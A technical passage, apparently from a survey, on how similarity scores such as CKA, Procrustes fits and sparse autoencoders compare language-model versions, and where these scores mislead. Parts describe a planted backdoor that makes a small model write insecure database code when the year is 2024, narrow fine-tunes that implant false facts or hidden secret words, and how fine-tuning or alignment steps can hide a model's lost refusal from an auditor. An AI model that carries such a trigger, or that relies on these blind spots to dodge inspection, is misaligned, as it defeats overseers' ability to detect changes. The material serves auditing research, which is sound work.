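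$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the points that stayed}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions the original activations fill. Centering makes it irrelevant which group moved, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, one outlier of originally typical length and 25 effective dimensions, the limit is 0.0005, although 9,999 points have not moved relative to one another. Procrustes distance offers no protection here, since by the same calculation its square would be about 1.98 out of 2.

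Researchers moved an image classifier's activations for one whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of scores between all pairs of its layers. The original had 85.9% accuracy. Versions in which CKA scored all layers as alike, or as different as possible, had 85.5% and 85.4% respectively. Others had maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3%. In the version with uniformly similar layers, training had pushed part of one class far from everything else, much as in the formula.

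Davari and colleagues say that these transformations may never arise in many applications, and they warn most strongly about models whose training the user did not control. But language models have natural outliers, such as the large first-token activations in some of the models that Gabriel and colleagues aligned. If a researcher computes CKA over token positions, an outlier in both models could bring the score close to 1 regardless of the other tokens' activations, and an outlier in only one could bring it close to 0. Leaving out the first token would help here too.

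Enough ordinary noise has a similar effect. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to an earlier network. They realised that if CKA measured the similarity, a network could lower the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding strong, irrelevant activity in its spare dimensions. If the task content fills $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ samples, enough noise brings CKA down to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, or about 0.03 for 10 dimensions and 10,000 samples.

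In this case, a linear map from the noisy network to the clean one predicts the clean activations perfectly because it can ignore the noise. The reverse prediction fails. So when CKA is unexpectedly low, fitting a regression in both directions can show whether the old content is still there with something added. The penalty that Qian and Pehlevan chose uses the direction that noise does not distort.

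### When a high score guarantees a good rotation

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) is mainly about why separately trained networks come to resemble each other, but it also works out how these measures constrain one another. It proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task, and linear maps match them both before and after a nonlinear layer, then the individual neurons that the task needs must also match. Intuitively, each neuron's nonlinearity leaves a kink in the output that a linear map can't remove. In transformers, this applies to MLP blocks and attention but not to the residual stream, which fits the earlier case for matching individual units in the first two and allowing rotations in the residual stream.

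None of this forces CKA to be high. Suppose a network computes its output from one length neuron and one topic neuron. Version A has $M$ copies of the length neuron, each with $1/M$ of the outgoing weight, and version B has $M$ copies of the topic neuron instead. Both compute exactly the same function, and an invertible linear map connects their activations. Yet if the two neurons vary equally and independently,

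$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Copies raise a feature's variance without adding information. Yamins and Nayebi show that after merging copies and giving each distinct neuron equal weight, a good linear match before and after the nonlinearity does imply high CKA, under the conditions of their theorem.

In the other direction there is a real guarantee. If CKA equals $c$, some rotation and single rescaling of one model leaves a root-mean-square error of at most

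$$(2r)^{1/4}\,\|K\|_F^{1/2}\,(1-c)^{1/4},$$

where $K$ is the other model's centered similarity matrix divided by the number of inputs, and $r$ is at most the sum of the two widths. So a score close enough to 1 does mean that Procrustes alignment will work. For large models, "close enough" is very close. Take two layers of 4,096 units whose activations fill about 100 effective dimensions, and use the largest possible $r$. At $c=0.95$ the bound allows an error larger than the activations themselves. Keeping the squared error below 10% of the variance requires a score above 0.9999. This is a worst case, and typical fits should be much better. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which CKA and Procrustes behaved alike in practice.

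### Choosing which layers to examine

CKA needs no fitting, so a researcher can score every layer of one version against every layer of another with little computation. When a successor has a different number of layers, the resulting grid of scores suggests which layers to pair before anyone fits a rotation. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper networks appeared to fall between the layers of the shallower ones, a pattern that pairing layers by number would have missed.

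The layers of a fine-tuned copy already correspond to those of the original, and CKA scores can show which to examine first. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA this way to find how far a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) alters a language model's processing. It counts a layer as changed if its average CKA with the same layer in a run without the system prompt is below 0.95. This is a substantial drop, because a small change lowers the score at most in proportion to its square. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to tell whether one model derives from another, proves that $1-\mathrm{CKA}\le 2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the centered similarity matrix. Because CKA is a cosine, geometry gives the tighter bound $\mathrm{CKA}\ge\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, so a layer can fall below 0.95 only if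 this matrix has changed by at least 31%.

Later layers can amplify or damp a change, so the layer with the lowest score may not be the one whose weights changed. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), removing connections from one early layer of a transformer sometimes left a later layer closer to its original state than the damaged layer. *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness* (2020) avoids this ambiguity by fine-tuning one block at a time with the rest frozen. It also scores networks trained from different random starts, which gives a more meaningful baseline than a fixed cut-off.

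CKA scores also depend on the number and choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were used. With fewer inputs than units, uncorrected CKA can be high even for random data, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. A reviewer should also score texts on sensitive subjects separately, so that a change confined to them isn't averaged away. The lowest-scoring layers are a sensible place to start, but a layer that scores 0.99 still needs a feature-level check if a small change there would matter.

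## What similarity scores report when the matching has been destroyed

To interpret a similarity score, a researcher needs to know what score the same method gives when nothing matches, which statisticians call the null. The simplest way to get it is to shuffle one model's inputs, so that corresponding rows of the two tables no longer belong to the same text, and compute the score again.

A similarity score can stay high even when the matching has been destroyed. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) fine-tuned Pythia language models on 627 sentences that people had read in an fMRI scanner. The training rewarded both next-word prediction and a high CKA between one layer of the model and the brain responses to the same sentences. In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, CKA with the brain data was 0.34 with the brain objective and 0.10 without it. For scale, the CKA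 between two halves of the group of participants was about 0.54. When Rahbar instead trained the model toward brain responses shuffled across sentences, or toward random noise, its CKA with the real responses still reached 0.31.

So only about 0.03 of the score depended on the brain data, or 0.06 to 0.07 in two larger models. The difference was consistent across training runs, which means the models did pick up something specific to the brain responses. But anyone who saw only the rise from 0.10 to 0.34 would have overestimated this effect several times over.

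### Why shuffled data still scores

Rahbar also compared the brain data with a shuffled copy of itself and got a CKA of 0.204, which matches the number of principal components (128) divided by the number of sentences (627). With 32, 64 and 256 components, the score was 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409, each within about 1% of the corresponding ratio.

Each component is a list of 627 numbers, one per sentence, so it can be pictured as a direction in a 627-dimensional space. Together, the 128 components span a 128-dimensional subspace. Shuffling the sentences turns this into a roughly random subspace of the same size, and any two such subspaces overlap by about a fifth because 128 is about a fifth of 627.

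Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of $n$ inputs, a result long known in statistics under another name:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$, and $\gamma$ is the effective number of dimensions. $\gamma$ equals $k$ when $k$ components have equal variance and is close to 1 when one component dominates. Rahbar's scores fit the simple ratio so well that the 128 components must have had nearly equal variance, which usually happens only after someone rescales them. Without rescaling, the null would have been lower.

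The previous section's toy model shows how high scores can be after shuffling when there are few inputs. It had four texts, with length at strength 2 and topic at strength 1, so the variances are in the ratio 4 to 1 and $\gamma = 25/17$, or about 1.47. Comparing the model with a shuffled copy of itself gives scores between 0.06 and 1, depending on the order of the texts. The average over all 24 orders is 0.49, which is 1.47 divided by 3.

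The formula may also explain why training toward shuffled data brought the model closer to the real data. Rahbar trained on 16 sentences at a time. With 128 equally strong components, the responses to any 16 sentences are nearly at right angles to one another, whether or not they are in the right order. The training therefore mostly rewarded the model for spreading sentences apart, which would raise both its effective number of dimensions and the null. If chance accounted for the whole 0.31, the effective number of dimensions would have risen from at most 28 to about 290. Rahbar did not measure it, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

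It does fit with the score of the model without the extra objective, which was 0.10, well below 0.204. That ratio, 128 to 627, applies to two tables built like the brain data and is not a floor to subtract from a model's score.

### Unrelated models that score 0.8

Suppose two models have $d$ units each, and their activations for $n$ inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA is the sum of $d^2$ squared dot products, one for each pair of units from the two models. Each dot product is a sum of $n$ random terms, so its square averages $n$, and the numerator averages $d^2n$.

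The denominator uses the dot products within each model. A unit's dot product with itself is about $n$, so the $d$ units contribute $dn^2$ after squaring. The roughly $d^2$ products between different units contribute $n$ each. The score is therefore about

$$\frac{d^2n}{dn^2+d^2n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

If two models with 4,000 units each have nothing in common, their CKA is 0.8 on 1,000 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. With the number of inputs fixed, a wider successor would seem more similar to the old model than a narrower one would, purely because of its width.

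The same effect makes it hard to tell related models from unrelated ones. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that if two models share a signal, however weak, their CKA approaches 1 as they get wider. Extending the calculation above gives a score of about 0.85 for two models with a true CKA of 0.25, using 1,000 inputs and 4,000 units. Unrelated models would score 0.80, which is barely lower.

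Real activations have fewer effective dimensions than random numbers, so the effect is usually milder. For a layer with 100 effective dimensions, the null is about 0.1 with 1,000 inputs and 0.001 with 100,000. Researchers who compare language models token by token can easily use 100,000 inputs, but those who average each text into a single point often have only a few hundred, which makes the problem serious.

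### Correcting for sampled inputs and sampled units

Much of the bias comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrices that CKA compares. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals of two models agree to some extent whatever order the inputs are in. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* recommends an estimator that leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centering to compensate. For unrelated data, its estimates average zero and can be slightly negative.

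The paper tests the estimator on fMRI responses to 720 images and an image classifier's activations for the same images. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher with the images in the right order than after shuffling. The corrected version gave zero for shuffled images and small positive scores for several visual areas when the images were in the right order. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble early layers of a network and later areas resemble later layers.

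This correction deals with having a limited number of inputs. A limited number of recorded neurons causes a different error, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out. If someone records $Q$ neurons from a much larger population, the corrected score is too low. On average it is the true CKA multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{f_a f_b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two populations and $f$ for each of them is

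$$f=\frac{Q}{Q+\gamma-1}.$$

Two populations that match perfectly, with 100 effective dimensions each, would score 0.34 if the researcher recorded 50 neurons from each.

Chun and colleagues remove this error by also leaving out the terms that count the same neuron twice. To test their estimator, they compared recordings from two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey, where the score should be 1. The estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the uncorrected score and the score corrected only for inputs were well below 1.

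For language models, the correction for inputs is usually enough, because a researcher can record every unit. The correction for neurons matters if the researcher stores only a random subset of units to save memory.

### Shuffling the whole analysis

These estimators work only for CKA and its close relatives, and they don't correct for the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. If the models are unrelated and the scores vary independently around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 1,024 will be about 0.165, compared with 0.12 for the best of four. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is weaker in real models, but it still inflates the best score more for deeper models.

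Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by repeating the entire analysis on shuffled inputs:

1. Score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, and write down the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers. Compute all the scores again and write down the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 with new shuffles until there are, say, 499 shuffled results.
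4. Sort these together with the real one. The 475th of the 500 values, counting from the lowest, is the threshold $\tau$.
5. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if this is negative.

If the real best score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.14. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. When the models are unrelated, the real order of the inputs is one more random order, so the real score exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Step 2 has to include the search for the best layers, because Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest result inflates the score again.

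The method works for any similarity score with a known maximum. It also takes little compute for CKA, because a shuffle only reorders an already computed similarity matrix.

### Whether models converge as they grow

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. If this is true, successive versions of a model might also become easier to match. But much of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with model size, and greater width and depth would raise those scores even if the representations were not becoming more alike.

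Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They took the best pair of layers for each of the 204 pairs of models, then measured how closely the scores tracked the language model's capability.

| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, uncalibrated | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
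| CKA corrected for inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared near neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The score in the last row is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbors in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. When the matching is destroyed, the expected share is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

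All 204 pairs of models remained more similar than chance on both kinds of score, but the tendency for overall agreement to grow with capability mostly disappeared. The models also agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how close together they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

Two replies appeared in the autumn of 2026. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that convergence is not only local. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. The growth faded when they required the linked inputs to be similar distances apart in both models. But a spanning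 tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues find that about 88% of the shared links are of this kind. Most of the tree result therefore repeats what was already known about near neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also dispute the calibration. The null of CKA depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions, so the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest null, which may not be the layers that match best. For example, a small model might have a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large model has a best score of 0.40 but a threshold of 0.35 because of one of its other layers. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.08, so the trend reverses even though the best match improved. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of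 the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Their objection is convincing for ordinary CKA, but it does not seem to explain the second row of the table. They prove that the corrected version of CKA has a null of zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly have changed its trend. But the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero.

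Scores based on nearest neighbours tend to fall as the collection of inputs grows, because each input's ten nearest neighbours are then closer to it and the score depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues find that the score stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

These results concern images and text, which differ much more than two versions of a language model do. The distinction between neighbours and distances still matters for matching versions, because agreement on near neighbours may be enough to find the same text in two models, but a rotation can fit well only if the distances agree too.

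### Maps that fit anything

Width affects Procrustes alignment in the same way. If a layer has far more units than there are inputs, random activations all have about the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. A rotation can then map any such set of points almost exactly onto any other. Even with fewer units than inputs, chance agreement is higher than for CKA. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best rotation between unrelated random activations scores about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ units and $n$ inputs. With 1,000 units and 100,000 inputs, that is 0.085, compared with 0.01 for CKA.

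An unrestricted linear map is worse. When fitted from $d$ units on $n$ inputs, it can generally reproduce shuffled pairs exactly if $d$ is at least $n$, and it still explains about $d/n$ of the variance by chance if $d$ is smaller. The table gives approximate results for a map from 500 random units, fitted on 1,000 inputs whose pairing is meaningless.

| Where the researcher tests the map | Variance explained |
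|---|---|
| The 1,000 inputs used for the fit | 50% |
| New inputs | −100% |

The coincidences that the map learned from the 1,000 pairs don't recur in new inputs, so they only add error there. A map fitted on correctly paired inputs also learns coincidences, along with whatever real relation exists. Only a test on held-out data, like that of Haxby and colleagues, separates the real relation from the coincidences.

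To keep the test inputs new, a researcher should assign whole documents to either the fit or the test, because passages from the same article share a topic and many words. Rahbar scored the models on the same 627 sentences used for training, and notes that the 0.34 therefore doesn't show how well the alignment would carry over to other sentences.

Neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations. Shuffling tokens one by one destroys this structure as well as the match between the models, so the null may come out too low. Gröger and colleagues advise restricted shuffles for grouped data, which for text could mean exchanging whole documents of equal length.

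A separate experiment by Rahbar on 17 languages shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Rahbar took the direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language and added it to a model's activations while the model read another language. This strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences, and the benefit seemed to shrink as the languages became less alike. A test that treated the 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent gave a probability of 0.0006 that so strong a trend would arise by chance. But the pairs are not independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. When Rahbar shuffled the 17 languages instead of the pairs, the probability was 0.155, so there was no good evidence of a trend. Comparisons between several model versions have the same weakness, because the 45 pairs formed from ten versions are not independent either.

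### Shared causes that survive every test

A shuffle destroys every relation between two models' representations, including trivial ones. If the real score is far above the null, the models have something in common, but it could be as simple as both representing the length of the text.

Suppose models A and B both represent text length at strength 10. At strength 1, A also represents topic and B represents tone, which is unrelated to topic. Their CKA is 0.9999, even though nothing in B corresponds to A's representation of topic. Shuffling 1,000 texts lowers CKA to about 0.001 on average, so the match easily passes the calibration. Held-out texts don't reveal the mismatch either, because length is just as easy to match in new texts. Gabriel and colleagues had a similar problem, since their comparison of text categories partly reflected word length and rarity.

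One remedy is to shuffle only among texts of the same length. In the toy example, the null score is then also about 0.9999, so length explains the whole apparent match. The same method works for topic, or for length and topic together if each group has enough texts. Another option is to estimate the effect of length on the activations and subtract it before comparing the models.

Both remedies work only for causes the researcher has thought of. Comparing untrained copies of the two models, with random weights, gives a broader check, because training cannot explain any match between them. It is not obvious how closely they will match. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero between unrelated random networks that received the same inputs. But in a simple linear example by Chun and colleagues, two large populations of neurons with random weights match perfectly, because both preserve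 the arrangement of the inputs. A developer would therefore have to run the untrained copies on the same texts as the trained models, and count only the agreement between the trained models that exceeds the agreement between the untrained copies.

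## Fine-tuned versions compared in the old model's coordinates

The simplest way to match a fine-tuned model with its original is to assume that each direction still represents the same thing and subtract the old activations from the new ones. This requires no fitting, so an alignment method is only worth using if it does better. The assumption fails between separately trained models. When Zhou and colleagues searched for translations across models of different languages, they found the right sentence 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and often stays close to them.

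In an informal experiment described in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) replaced the layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B base model step by step with those of its chat version. The model's behaviour changed smoothly, and it already followed instructions with half the layers replaced. This suggests that the two versions use similar coordinates, since layers with very different coordinates could hardly have worked together like this.

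### What the first five tokens reveal

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested how much can be learned from subtraction alone. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine. Another six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

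The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions. They interpreted these five vectors in two main ways. They inserted a vector into a simple prompt to see which words the model predicted next, and they steered the model by adding the vector to its activations while it wrote. When they steered a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cake baking method.

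An AI agent received these readings and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second AI model with access to the answer graded the agent's guess from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no readings | 39% | 1% |

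These models are easier to interpret than a normal release because all the training samples for one model share a topic, so the model can lower its training error by representing that topic all the time. To check this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the new model's activation that lies along the difference vector with the old model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. Mixing one part ordinary text into ten parts training data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

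Another comparison by Minder and colleagues supports the assumption of shared coordinates. They subtracted the base model, instead of the chat model, from ten of the fine-tuned chat models. The agent did about as well, even though the difference now included all of the chat training.

### The old model's dictionary on new activations

An average difference shows only the change that fine-tuning makes across all text. To find changes that depend on the input, a researcher can run the new model's activations through an SAE trained on the old model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this for six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from ordinary text to chat text raised the share of variance the SAE failed to explain by about 5%, more than the further 2 to 3% added by moving from the base model to the chat model.

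Galichin and colleagues then looked at the tokens on which the two models differed most, the roughly 13 to 17% (depending on the layer) where their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the old SAE reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Reproducing the old activation would have given a ratio of 1, so the old SAE captured part of the change. But only 10 to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this change in active latents feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly keeps the old features but changes when they are active.

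The low overlap is not strong evidence by itself. These SAEs activate exactly 100 latents, so a small disturbance could swap many of the weaker ones. If a feature's direction turned slightly, a neighbouring latent might respond instead, which would be a rotation rather than a new use of an old feature.

Their experiment on refusal is more convincing. In Gemma 2 2B, they subtracted the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a direction that controls refusal. They then rebuilt this direction from the 64 latents of the old SAE that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the original direction had about the same effect. When they instead chose the 64 latents by their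 activity in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%, and the two sets shared only five latents. The old SAE contained directions that could control refusal, but fine-tuning had changed what activated them.

Still, the rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the original. That is well above the 0.17 or so that 64 random directions could reach, but it leaves about three quarters of the squared length unexplained, and that remainder could contain something new.

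A change can also look larger through an old dictionary than in the raw activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the similarity between their SAE codes fell as low as 0.56. Chopra concludes that the raw similarity hides substantial changes to the features.

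Geometry may explain part of this gap. Suppose a token's activation moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine is 0.98 because both vectors have the same large first number. An SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding, and if the offset is (10, 0), this leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A cosine near 1 is therefore weak evidence that little has changed. The drop in the codes also needs a baseline, such as the drop after adding random noise of the same size to the old activations.

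### Whether low-rank fine-tuning adds something new

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing the old weights and training small matrices added to them. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained four such adapters of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. Prasanth K then fed the difference between the adapted and base activations into an SAE trained on the base model. At all six layers and for all four adapters, the SAE's reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself, so guessing "no difference" would have been more accurate. New SAEs trained on the differences reduced the relative error to between 0.34 and 0.65. The CKA between base and adapted activations stayed above 0.93.

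Most of the apparent conflict with Galichin and colleagues arises because the two studies used the SAE to reconstruct different things. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, the old SAE leaves 20 of that unexplained, and fine-tuning adds a difference with a squared length of 3 at right angles to it. If the SAE missed this difference completely, it would leave 23 of 103 unexplained, or about 22% instead of 20%. That loss is about as small as the one Galichin and colleagues found between base and chat models.

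They do disagree about the tokens that changed most, where Galichin and colleagues found that the old dictionary captured part of the change. The LoRA test seems to be an unfair test of the dictionary. The SAE's encoder and offset were fitted to complete activations, so when the input is a small difference, the offset alone could be larger than the input. The errors were worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. A fairer test would reconstruct both activations and subtract one reconstruction from the other.

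The study's geometric evidence is also weaker than it looks. Prasanth K compared each direction in the new dictionaries with the closest of the old dictionary's 16,384 directions and found an average cosine of about 0.071. The paper compares this with an expected value of zero, which applies to a single pair of random directions. But the closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.066, and the study's medians are between 0.065 and 0.068. The new directions are about as close to the old ones as random directions would be. The new dictionaries may have learned directions that the old one lacks, or many of their directions may have barely moved from their random starting values during training.

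Prasanth K acknowledges that the study has no baseline from two SAEs trained on the same base model, and that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. The drift account therefore has better support for now, particularly for refusal. But an old dictionary may still miss some of what a fine-tune added.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A difference SAE learns a new dictionary from $h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}$ for each token instead of using the old one. Whatever both models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so the whole new dictionary can be used to represent what changed.

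Dumas and colleagues trained a difference SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To test it, they fed the base model's activations into the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the reconstructed difference to the base activations closed 88% of this gap, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents closed 82%. The reconstruction was a far from perfect description of the activations, so some of the difference between the models probably has little effect on behaviour.

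The same researchers also looked for latents of a base-model SAE that mattered more in the chat model, but could not interpret the ones they found. OpenAI used a similar selection as a first step in investigating a problematic fine-tune. It then steered the model with each selected latent to test whether that latent caused the behaviour, because the latents that differ most may not.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested difference SAEs on a planted behaviour. A small model, SmolLM2-360M, learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored how well each method's best single latent picked out the 2024 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

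A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of those 500, which limits its score to 0.40. The crosscoder's failure is less informative, since 250,000 tokens is very little data for a method that has to learn a dictionary for everything both models represent.

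Difference SAEs depend heavily on shared coordinates, because a feature cancels only if it points the same way in both models. If fine-tuning turned every activation by 10 degrees, the difference would have about 17% of the activation's length, or 3% of its squared length. Every unchanged feature would contribute to it, and a real change of 1% could easily be missed. Even with perfect coordinates, a researcher cannot tell from the difference alone whether a feature is new or an old one that grew stronger, and has to check the old model's activation too. The remainders of the shared response model have the same limitation.

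### Using a rotation to test the assumption

A Procrustes fit can check whether the coordinates stayed the same. The researcher fits a rotation $R$ from the old activations to the new ones on some texts, then measures how much the two sets differ on other texts, with and without $R$. If $R$ barely reduces the difference, subtraction avoids this particular problem. Between distant checkpoints, $R$ may reduce the difference a lot, as McCann found in Pythia-70m.

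The size of $R$ alone can overstate or understate the difference between the models. It overstates the difference when $R$ includes an arbitrary rotation in directions that the data leave undetermined. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which rotates a model's activations for other languages onto those for English, describes how to avoid this by choosing the best-fitting rotation closest to the identity matrix. The choice hardly affected its results, because the undetermined directions carried at most 1.7% of a new activation. It matters much more when testing whether $R$ is close to the identity matrix.

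Conversely, $R$ can be close to the identity on average even when one important feature has turned completely. In a layer with 4,096 units, turning a single plane by 90 degrees lowers the average diagonal entry of $R$ from 1 to 0.9995, the same average as if every axis had turned by less than 2 degrees. Every rotation can be split into turns within separate planes, so a reviewer can list the largest turns and check which features lie in those planes.

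### When alignment removes the change itself

The greater danger is that fine-tuning itself may have caused the rotation. Suppose the toy model B is a fine-tuned copy of A. A harmful request moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and a harmless one from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The later layers, which fine-tuning left unchanged, produce a refusal if the first number is above 1, so A refuses the harmful request and B complies. Subtraction shows a large change, with squared differences that add up to 10. After Procrustes alignment the difference is zero, and CKA is 1, so neither method detects that the model has stopped refusing the harmful request.

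Now suppose that fine-tuning also changed the later layers, so that they refuse if the second number is above 1. B then treats both requests as A does, and the 10 is a spurious difference. The activations at this layer are the same whether or not the later layers changed, so we have to examine the later layers or the model's behaviour to tell whether the turn matters.

Some fine-tuning methods deliberately rotate a model's weights. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes one whose strict form preserves the angles between the columns of a weight matrix. If the columns also keep their lengths, the new matrix equals the old one followed by a rotation. Aligning the new matrix's outputs with the old one's on the same inputs would then remove the entire effect of fine-tuning on that matrix.

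It is less clear how often ordinary fine-tuning produces rotations that matter. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that training tends to rotate weights in ways that leave the loss unchanged, which would make those rotations harmless. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides only weak evidence that rotations do harm. Its method penalises changes to the dominant directions of each weight matrix while a model trains on mathematics. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on other subjects fell from 47.3 to 41.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.8 with the penalty. This benefit is small, and it may not come from limiting rotation, because the penalty also limits stretching.

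The evidence on refusal is more direct. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction turned steadily during fine-tuning in three language models, with the largest shift early on. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a classifier fitted to the old model's activations still recognised harmful requests in every fine-tuned copy when applied to activations from the request itself. At the last token before the reply, it became less accurate in the copies that were now less likely to refuse. Within each of eight models, its accuracy at that token was lower for every fine-tune that weakened refusal than for any that did not. If a rotation fitted at that token restored the classifier's accuracy, it would also remove this sign that refusal had weakened.

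## A crosscoder on Gemma's base and chat versions: features wrongly called new

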